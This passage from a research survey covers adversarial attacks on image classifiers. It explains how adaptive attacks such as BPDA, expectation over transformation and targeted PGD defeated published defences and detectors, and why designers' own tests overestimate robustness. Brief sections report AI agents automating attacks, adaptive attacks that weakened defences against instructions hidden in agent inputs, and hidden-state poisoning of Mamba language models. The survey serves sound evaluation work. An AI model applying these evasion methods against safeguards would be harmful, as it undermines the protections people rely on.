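A classifier that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time. Suppose the average loss has a slope of 0.1 with respect to some pixel, and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign 54% of the time. The average of 100 gradients has the right sign 84% of the time, and the average of 400 has it 98% of the time. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged gradients over the random choices at every step of the attack, a method called expectation over transformation.

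One of the nine defences resized each ImageNet photograph at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack using more sizes and positions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the altered image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

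If a defence averages a network's outputs over altered copies of the input, an attack has to include that averaging when it computes gradients. Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, blends the input with several other images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tested it by running several attacks that ignored the blending and then averaging the adversarial images these produced, which left about 57% accuracy. The evaluators instead computed each gradient through the blending, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same adversarially trained network without the defence.

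### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long loop before classifying an image, and a gradient has to pass back through every round. Over 50 rounds, the gradient shrinks to about $10^{-15}$ of its original size if each round halves it, or grows to more than 600 million times that size if each round multiplies it by 1.5.

Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the picture from an image generator $G$ that best matches the input, then classifies that picture. Analysis by Synthesis uses a similar search. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the search by changing variables and looking for a code $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is close to the original image but which the classifier mislabels. Because $G$ can produce this picture exactly, a perfect search would return it unchanged, so the attack can ignore the search.

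Defense-GAN searches for the image closest to the input that its generator can produce, then classifies that image instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial MNIST images that the generator can produce, so the defence would fail if its search worked perfectly. The real search is imperfect and altered some of these images enough to spoil the attack. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy. The remaining protection came from the flaw in the search rather than the principle behind the defence.

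### Thermometer encoding and low-precision networks

Thermometer encoding makes the first layer of a network respond to pixel values in steps. It replaces each value with a row of digits, each of which is 1 if the pixel exceeds that digit's threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 gives 1111111000. The designers, who included Goodfellow, wanted to break the linearity that he and his colleagues had blamed for adversarial inputs.

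Rounding pixel values protects MNIST digits but not photographs. If the values are spread evenly and rounded to ten levels, an attack that shifts each pixel by up to 0.031 can change the rounded value of about six pixels in ten.

On CIFAR-10 at that budget, the designers reported 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding by replacing each digit with a ramp that starts to rise at the digit's threshold. The ramp is a crude approximation. At a pixel value of 0.66, for example, it has no slope for the seventh digit, the next one an attacker could switch on. The attack still reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget.

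The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, while Mądry and colleagues' network, which lacks the encoding, kept 47% in the same study. The encoding therefore made adversarial training less effective, as the k-winners units did, because the attack used in training was too weak.

Binarised networks take this further by restricting weights and unit outputs to two values, usually +1 and −1, so each unit computes a step function. Training them, like training spiking networks, requires a smooth substitute for the gradient, which an attacker can also use. A failed attack with the true gradient would therefore be little evidence of robustness.

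EMPIR is the closest case among the thirteen defences. It takes a majority vote of three networks. One is ordinary, and the other two restrict unit outputs to four values and weights to sixteen values in one network and four in the other. The designers' 40-step attack left 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The evaluators averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the result for 100 steps, which left 1.5% at less than a third of that budget. An attack must fool at least two of the three networks to change the vote, so this one must have fooled at least one low-precision network on nearly every image.

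### Which defences kept part of their gain

Of the nine ICLR defences, two changed how the network computes: thermometer encoding and a method that randomly switches off units. Four transformed or cleaned the image first, one detected adversarial inputs, and two were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues report that they completely circumvented six of the seven defences that masked their gradients and partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN. They could not disprove the claims for the two forms of adversarial training, although the claim for one was only 16% accuracy at half the usual budget.

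The evaluators chose the thirteen defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas. Nearly all of the designers had tried an adaptive attack, compared with a third in the 2018 study, but all thirteen defences still lost accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for some of them.

| Defence | How it works | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Earlier attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
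| Max-Mahalanobis centres | Picks the nearest fixed centre | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Averages networks trained to differ on wrong classes | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | As above | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
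| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector per class and picks the highest score | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Six of the thirteen defences are architectural in a broad sense: k-winners units, the generative classifier of Li and colleagues, Max-Mahalanobis centres and three ensembles, including EMPIR. The adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of all six to below 5%.

The defences that kept more accuracy under attack did so mostly because of how they were trained. Adversarial training accounts for the 32% and 37% in the table, and both figures are lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. ME-Net without adversarial training is an exception. When the evaluators removed its reconstruction step and attacked the network behind it, they could not push accuracy below 10%. Training on images with missing pixels seems to have given the network a little real resistance.

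The ensemble trained for diversity was originally tested with only ten steps of PGD, and a stronger version of the same attack removed most of its accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original, then reduced accuracy to zero.

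### AutoAttack and the RBF units

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack, including two designs based on distance. One is Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' network with RBF blocks, and the other uses Max-Mahalanobis centres. The table compares them with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network.

| Attack | RBF blocks, MNIST, 0.3 | Fixed centres, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, MNIST, 0.3 |
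|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.86% | 93.52% | 98.53% |
| Originally reported | 64.25% | 31.4% | 89.62% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 30.50% | 89.48% | 90.57% |
| PGD, logit ratio | 0.00% | 0.00% | 90.57% |
| FAB | 0.01% | 0.00% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 0.00% | 35.82% | 88.56% |
| All four | 0.00% | 0.00% | 88.50% |

RBF units have therefore had an independent test with AutoAttack, which reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The originally reported 64.25% came from the ten-step momentum attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the network on every digit, while PGD with the usual loss failed on almost a third. This confirms that the blocks masked the gradients. The tested network was slightly less accurate on clean digits than the published one (98.86% against 99.42%), so it may have been a retrained copy, but that could hardly explain a fall to zero.

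The result for fixed centres bears more directly on networks that classify by distance. Each logit is minus the distance to a centre. In the evaluation of the thirteen defences, the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Softmax then gives the nearest class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. An attack that instead minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn lowered it to under 0.5%.

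Neither re-evaluation included a deep RBF network with learned centres, but the same attack would suit one. Adding adversarial training to the fixed centres produced real resistance, with 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Mądry and colleagues' network reached 44.04% without fixed centres.

AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate robustness. It left a k-winners network with 18.50% accuracy, while the adaptive attack left a similar one with 0.16%. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, did not fool the k-winners network on any additional images. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to classifiers with random components by averaging 20 gradients per step. In all nine of their tests, the adapted attack gave a lower accuracy than reported. For a version of JEM, the combined classifier and image generator, accuracy was 9.92% instead of the reported 47.6%.

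### Warning signs of a weak test

A reader can often spot a weak attack from the published figures alone, because some results are impossible if the attacks work properly. Athalye and colleagues list the first five of these signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could have started with the same step and kept the result, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker who knows everything about the model can also run any black-box attack. On the adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, transferred inputs left 67% accuracy and the designers' gradient attack left 80%.
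- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so success must be possible.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every change allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one.
- Random changes fool the model where a gradient attack does not. A search guided by useful gradients should find adversarial inputs more easily than blind guessing.
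- An adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence. Knowing the defence should normally help an attacker a great deal. With Mixup inference, the designers' adaptive attack left about 57% accuracy and the attack that ignored the defence left 63.4%.

Designers sometimes misread signs of gradient masking. The error-correcting ensemble kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, though accuracy should have reached zero well before that point. Its designers noted that accuracy fell as the budget grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking.

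A test can be flawed even when it shows no warning signs. The evaluators initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks, because the design was simple and its designers had built a sensible adaptive attack. But that attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, which it could do by raising every detector's score equally, leaving the label unchanged. Raising one wrong class's score relative to the others reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

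### Why designers' own tests err in one direction

Almost every mistake in an attack makes the model look more resistant than it is. If the steps are too small, the run too short or the gradient wrong, the attack misses adversarial inputs and the measured accuracy rises. An attack can make the model look less resistant than it is only by breaking the rules of the evaluation, for instance by exceeding the perturbation budget, as in the first evaluation of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble. Anyone with the altered images can detect that by measuring them, whereas detecting a missed adversarial input requires finding it.

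A designer who measures 5% accuracy will look for a fault in the defence, but one who measures 60% has less reason to look for a fault in the attack, so a faulty attack can go unnoticed. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a claim of resistance, while no number of failed attacks proves it.

Croce and Hein's results fit this account. Only one of the 49 models did better under AutoAttack than its designers had reported, by 0.03 percentage points. Honest errors alone can produce this pattern. One of the thirteen defences had its own implementation of PGD, which left out the step that takes the gradient's sign. At a budget of 0.1, this attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with another loss. The gap led the evaluators to inspect the code.

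### The defenders' reply

Designers can answer that a successful attack refutes one implementation, not the idea behind it. The case of the missing sign supports them, because the defence used the same faulty PGD to estimate an image's distance from the boundary between classes, and the evaluators thought it would probably have worked better with the standard version. They also say they do not consider the techniques behind the thirteen defences worthless, and that some versions may well improve resistance.

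This is a fair limit on what an attack can show, but the idea still lacks evidence. A designer who believes a better version would resist attacks has to build it and test it with a new adaptive attack. Surviving the old attack isn't enough, because for any given attack, someone can build a model that stops it but is still vulnerable to others.

The attacks can also be faulty or unfair. Athalye and colleagues rebuilt several defences and, in one case, replaced the original image generator with a different one. The original might have done better. There is less doubt about the evaluations of the thirteen defences, because the designers of twelve confirmed that they were accurate. The designers of the thirteenth did not respond.

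Some designers instead point to the amount of computation an attack requires. Athalye and colleagues reject this argument because a model is no more resistant if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their objection matters for diffusion classifiers, where the computation needed for a thorough attack has so far limited independent testing.

### Letting AI agents run the attacks

The evaluators of the thirteen defences concluded that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could design such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must write a program that produces adversarial inputs. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from published research and 24 that experts had rewritten as exercises. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than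 half its clean value.

Claims of resistance are also hard to check because published code is often difficult to run. While assembling the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code, tried for a few hours to run each one and succeeded with only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions.

The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that attack to PGD. In the first version of the study, the best agent on the research code ran 31 of the 51 implementations, made 22 differentiable, and defeated 11 of those. Most of its failures came before it had a gradient, but when a gradient existed and pointed in a useless direction, it never found a remedy. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written in one obsolete version of a software library, but this does not show how resistant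 those defences are.

In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents defeated 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the research implementations. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably defeat more.

More recent work has automated attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Its adaptive attacks weakened four of the five defences that had withstood a fixed set of attacks.

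## Whether architecture matters when training is equal

Most of the defences that kept some accuracy under adaptive attacks used adversarial training. If resistance comes mainly from training, networks of different designs should be about equally resistant when they have the same size, data and training method. Researchers have tested this mostly on convolutional networks and transformers, the two most common kinds of image classifier.

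### The case for training

Mądry and colleagues made ordinary convolutional networks resistant by changing only how they trained them. One of their experiments suggests why the same training could work for other designs. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but with almost the same loss, so other gradient-based attacks probably would not find much worse changes. A network that learns to withstand PGD should therefore withstand those attacks too. This argument fails for designs that hide their gradients, such as k-winners units.

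*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect the same weakness in every architecture. It argues that images contain many faint patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does not stop it from relying on them.

Suppose the pixels of 28 × 28 images average 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other, and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single pixel is a weak guide to the class, but the average of all 784 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.1/28, or about 0.0036, so a classifier that compares this average with 0.5 is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 can move the average to the other class's value, which makes the classifier wrong 99.7% of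 the time. An RBF network with a centre at each class's average image would make the same mistakes.

To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered images until a network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. A new network trained on them still learned to classify unaltered images, so the changes must have carried real information about the classes. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that were sceptical of these findings went on to replicate and extend them.

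The account also explains why adversarial inputs transfer between designs, including from a maxout network to an RBF network in the 2014 experiment. Networks that learn from the same data find the same fragile features. An architecture can help only if it prevents the network from using these features, which should reduce accuracy on clean images because the features are useful there. Accuracy does fall in networks with limited sensitivity and in those trained adversarially. The explanation is not settled, though, because Gorton and Lewis trace at least part of the problem to how networks store features.

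### Transformers against convolutional networks

A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention layers combine information from all of them. In 2021, Shao and colleagues claimed that transformers resist adversarial inputs better than convolutional networks, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues claimed that transformers handle unusual images better if first trained on enough data.

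Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that both studies had compared a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of about 86 million. Shao and colleagues' networks had also been trained differently. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters, with the transformer DeiT-S, which has 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the clean accuracies were 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

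Without adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced both networks' accuracy to 0% at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The transformer did better only at a budget about 16 times smaller, with 22.1% accuracy compared with 17.8% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then trained both on adversarial inputs from a single PGD step. The table gives the results at 4/255.

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
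|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

GELU is a smooth version of ReLU and the usual activation function in transformers. Switching ResNet-50 from ReLU to GELU raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 percentage points, leaving a difference of 0.01 points between it and the transformer. Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture. Their result therefore shows that a small component can matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

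The training differed because each network needed its own optimiser and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). ResNet-50's training became unstable or collapsed with the transformer's settings. When Bai and colleagues trained the transformer with ResNet-50's settings, its accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%, close to the 32.26% of the ReLU version of ResNet-50. Neither family therefore had a clear advantage under PGD with either network's settings.

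The training recipe also explained the transformer's apparent advantage against patch attacks, which cover a small part of the image with an optimised texture. With no adversarial training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. ResNet-50 reached 48.6% when trained with the transformer's three augmentation methods. CutMix helped most; it pastes part of one training image into another and so resembles the attack.

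Transformers kept their lead on unusual images, such as photographs taken in fog or redrawn in another style. However, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) described redesigned convolutional networks that did as well as transformers, and *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found no clear winner between the best networks of each kind. These images are not chosen to defeat a particular network, so the results are weak evidence about resistance to attack.

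### How much the training recipe adds on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved the training of several networks one step at a time. They compared a vision transformer, ViT-S, with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. They also varied the stem, the first part of the network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually with overlapping filters.

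The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Each row adds one change to the training in the row above.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patches | ViT-S, patches | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from an accurate ordinary network | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
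| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Better training raised each network's score by 11.5 to 13.7 points. With the same stem and training, the gap between the two families ranged from 7.3 points in ConvNeXt's favour to 2.1 in the transformer's. A comparison that ended at the second row with the convolutional stem would have favoured the transformer.

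The networks were trained with the same data, attack and number of epochs, but they were not perfectly matched. ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and ViT-S about 22 million. Training also started from ordinary networks that came from different sources, and those with a convolutional stem needed 100 extra epochs of ordinary training.

Architecture had a larger effect on accuracy under attacks that were not used in training. Singh and colleagues trained all the networks only against $\ell_\infty$ changes, but also attacked them with $\ell_2$ changes of length up to 2. After the full training, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under this $\ell_2$ attack from 38.0% to 48.4% and ViT-S's from 37.5% to 50.4%. Among larger networks with this stem, ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points more accurate than ViT-B under $\ell_\infty$ attack but 7.2 points less accurate under $\ell_2$ attack.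 Singh and colleagues have no explanation for the effect of the stem, and they conclude that neither family is clearly better.

### Depth, width and activation functions

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) held the training method fixed and changed the architecture of a convolutional network. They started with ResNet-50 and kept the network at about 26 million parameters.

One of their changes was to make the network deeper and narrower. A residual network has several stages, each with a depth (its number of blocks) and a width (its number of channels). They summarized a network's shape as the average ratio of width to depth across all stages except the last.

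Peng and colleagues adversarially trained many random designs and found that the most resistant had average width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50's ratio is 32, because its first three stages have widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6. Their own version has widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13, for a ratio of about 9.

The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet under ten steps of PGD at 4/255 as they added each change.

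| Network | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| Deeper and narrower | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| Gentler, wider convolutional stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| Smooth activation (SiLU) | 62.02% | 39.65% |

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks let the network strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. Earlier work had found that these blocks reduce resistance to adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues traced this to a setting that compressed the channel information too far.

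With a stronger form of adversarial training, the architectural changes raised ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.2 points for ResNet-50, 6.5 for ResNet-101 and 6.9 for a wider network. These gains from architecture alone are substantial, though smaller than those Singh and colleagues obtained from better training. Unlike most gains in resistance, they also came with higher clean accuracy.

Some changes that help a network with unusual images make it less accurate under attack. Wang and colleagues recommended fewer activation layers for unusual images, but when Peng and colleagues cut the activation layers in each block from three to one, average accuracy under PGD fell from 30.4% to 24.8%. A network's accuracy on unusual images is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack.

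On CIFAR-10, the same principles raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 0.3 to 3.5 points. These gains can be compared with the results for WideResNet-70-16, a network of 267 million parameters.

| Training | Standard network | Redesigned network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| Newer recipe, 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
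| Newer recipe, 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

The newer recipe and the generated images added 20.5 points to the standard network, over ten times the largest gain from redesigning it. The gain from the redesign also shrank as the training improved.

These results help with a dispute over whether a network must be larger to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues argued that a network needs more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images, because its boundaries have to bend around the whole region of permitted changes to each image. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) replied that the networks Mądry and colleagues used left much of their capacity unused, and that extra capacity makes a network less resistant. It cited a simple classifier from Tanay and Griffin's work that picks the class with the nearest average and resists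 adversarial inputs when suitably regularised.

Making Peng and colleagues' standard networks about seven times larger raised accuracy under AutoAttack modestly, from 48.45% to 50.19% with ordinary adversarial training and from 61.66% to 65.02% with a million generated images. The gain was larger with the additional training data.

### What more data and computing power can achieve

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

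$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

When the generated training images are good, the best way to use extra computation is to increase network size $N$ and dataset size $D$ at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for making each about three times as large. By this rule, the previous record holder was too big for its dataset. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million. A larger run, with 500 million training samples, reached 73.71%.

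But the formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 AI processors. They conclude that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures, not just larger training runs. Since they fitted the formula only to WideResNets, another model class might improve faster or level off higher.

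Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether 90% might be a limit of the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the viewers chose the same wrong class as the network.

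This supports Fort's complaint that some permitted changes alter what an image shows, and it gives a rough estimate of the problem's size. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, so invalid images account for only part of its failures. The estimate depends on three viewers, all researchers on the project. They also misread some of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes.

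### Which architectures lead the benchmark

The leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench have changed little in design. Peng and colleagues' modified WideResNet led in 2023 with 71.07% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues passed it in 2024 with a standard WideResNet. Bunzel reports that the record has since risen to 75.28%. On ImageNet, the two best networks in Singh and colleagues' 2023 comparison were a ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem, at 56.28%, and a Swin transformer, at 56.16%. The Swin transformer limits most of its attention to small windows of the image.

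All the networks named here depend on adversarial training, and none is an RBF, capsule, generative, brain-inspired or Bayesian network. RobustBench's rules partly explain why some of these classes are missing. They exclude Analysis by Synthesis and also the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which would otherwise rank near the top of the leaderboard on its reported accuracy.

RBF and capsule networks face no such barrier in their usual form, and RobustBench also accepts networks with provable guarantees. Their absence is therefore stronger evidence against them, though their designers may never have trained them on tens of millions of generated images. In the smaller tests where both kinds of network were adversarially trained, capsule networks and networks with fixed centres performed about as well as ordinary ones.

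### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and state-space models

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have revived interest in RBF units. An ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight, but these networks pass each one through its own learned curve and add the results:

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i).$$

Some versions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) build their curves from radial basis functions, and the title of a 2024 paper says that KANs are RBF networks. This similarity does not imply that KANs have the resistance to adversarial inputs that Goodfellow and colleagues hoped for. A classical RBF unit measures the distance of the whole input from a centre, while each function in a KAN takes only one number. Where the curves are steep, small changes to many inputs can still add up, as they do in a linear unit.

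*Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) describes the resistance of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks across different designs as "largely unexplored". A benchmark for them, *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), has since appeared. A convincing comparison would need to adversarially train both a Kolmogorov-Arnold network and an ordinary network of equal size, then test them with attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack.

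State-space models such as Mamba process their input as a sequence and keep a running summary of it, called the hidden state. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compared image classifiers of this type with transformers and convolutional networks. The smaller state-space models withstood white-box attacks better than Swin transformers of similar size, but the larger ones did not. Without adversarial training, every network's accuracy fell almost to zero under PGD.

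In language models, Mamba's design seems to introduce a weakness. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes short texts that overwrite the model's hidden state, erasing information from earlier text. The same texts did not severely affect transformers, which can access the earlier text directly. These attacks insert new text rather than make small changes to an image, but they show that architecture can determine which attacks work.

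### A transformer that plays Go

The board game Go allows a similar test without small pixel changes. The strongest Go programs combine a neural network with a search through possible moves, and they play far better than people. But another program can learn to beat them with a strategy that loses to human amateurs. In the best-known version, the cyclic attack, the attacker gets its opponent to form a ring of stones and then captures it.

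Go programs from several developers shared this weakness, and most or all of them used convolutional networks. The developer of KataGo, the strongest open-source program, suggested that convolution might be the cause. A convolutional network combines neighbouring points, so it might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that rule might fail on large rings. A transformer can compare distant points directly, so it might avoid the mistake.

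Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and training the new program similarly, through games against itself. The program reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. The researchers then trained an attacker that could query the program's network but not compute its gradients.

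The attacker again used a cyclic attack, and won 78% of games even when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attacker, which had trained only against a convolutional network, also won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 positions per move, a low rate but remarkable for such a weak player. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution is not the cause and that self-play training is a likely explanation, although a much deeper transformer or another design might still avoid the weakness.

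Adversarial training also gave only partial protection. KataGo's developer had added cyclic positions to its training, and Tseng and colleagues put another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. At the same search effort of 65,536 positions, new attackers beat the first program in 56% of games and the second in 42%. Both rates are lower than the 78% against the transformer, but the programs differed in strength and the attackers in training time. Each program could defeat the attacks it had trained against, but lost to variations that a person would find no harder to handle.

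## Whether refusing an unfamiliar input counts as resistance

A classifier that cannot label altered images correctly could still be safe if it refused to label them. Researchers have claimed this kind of safety for several of the proposed architectures. The shallow RBF network of 2014 had low confidence when it was wrong, deep RBF networks refuse images too far from every centre, and some capsule networks flag images they cannot reconstruct. Judging these claims requires a measure that accounts for refusals.

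### Scoring a classifier that can refuse

With a reject option, an attack succeeds only if the classifier accepts the altered image and gives it a wrong label. A classifier that refused everything would never fail by that rule, so refusing an unaltered image has to count as an error. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, therefore counts an image $x$ with label $y$ as safe only if

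$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\bot$ is a refusal. The share of safe images is the robust accuracy with detection.

Most reject options compare a confidence or a distance with a threshold. Suppose an evaluator tests one classifier on 1,000 images with two thresholds.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
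|---|---|---|
| Clean images refused | 20 | 200 |
| Clean images accepted with a wrong label | 45 | 15 |
| Clean images accepted with the right label | 935 | 785 |
| Of these, accepted with a wrong label after the attack | 600 | 235 |
| Safe images | 335 | 550 |

The strict threshold raises robust accuracy from 33.5% to 55.0% but refuses ten times as many clean images. If a refusal is $c$ times as bad as a wrong label, the total penalty on clean images is $45 + 20c$ with the loose threshold and $15 + 200c$ with the strict one. Without an attack, the strict threshold is therefore better only if a refusal is less than a sixth as bad as a wrong label.

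*Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) describes Chow's rule, which is the best policy when $c$ is known. The classifier refuses whenever its highest class probability is below $1 - c$, so at $c = 0.1$ it answers only if it is at least 90% confident. The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, but an attacker looks for inputs where they are wrong.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes between refusing an input because it is ambiguous between classes and refusing it because it is unlike the training data. An adversarial input may be neither. If the attacker moves an image's features deep into a wrong class's region, those features are unambiguous and similar to those of the training data.

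### Aiming at the wrong class and acceptance together

A threshold easily catches attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. But an attacker who knows about the threshold can keep altering the image until it passes, as with deep RBF networks.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this by treating refusal as one more class. If $Z_i$ are the classifier's logits and $D$ is the detector's output, positive for a suspicious image, the extra class gets the logit

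$$Z_{\text{refuse}} = (D+1)\,\max_i Z_i .$$

Suppose an altered picture of a cat has logits of 4 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", and $D = 0.5$. The refusal logit is 9, so the system refuses the image. If the attacker lowers $D$ to −0.2 without changing the other logits, the refusal logit falls to 4.8 and the system labels the image "dog". An ordinary attack that makes the "dog" logit higher than every other logit, including the one for refusal, therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

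### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who ignored the detector. An attacker who knew the detector could evade all ten. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ change that such an attacker needed to produce a chosen wrong class.

| What the detector examines | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
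|---|---|---|---|
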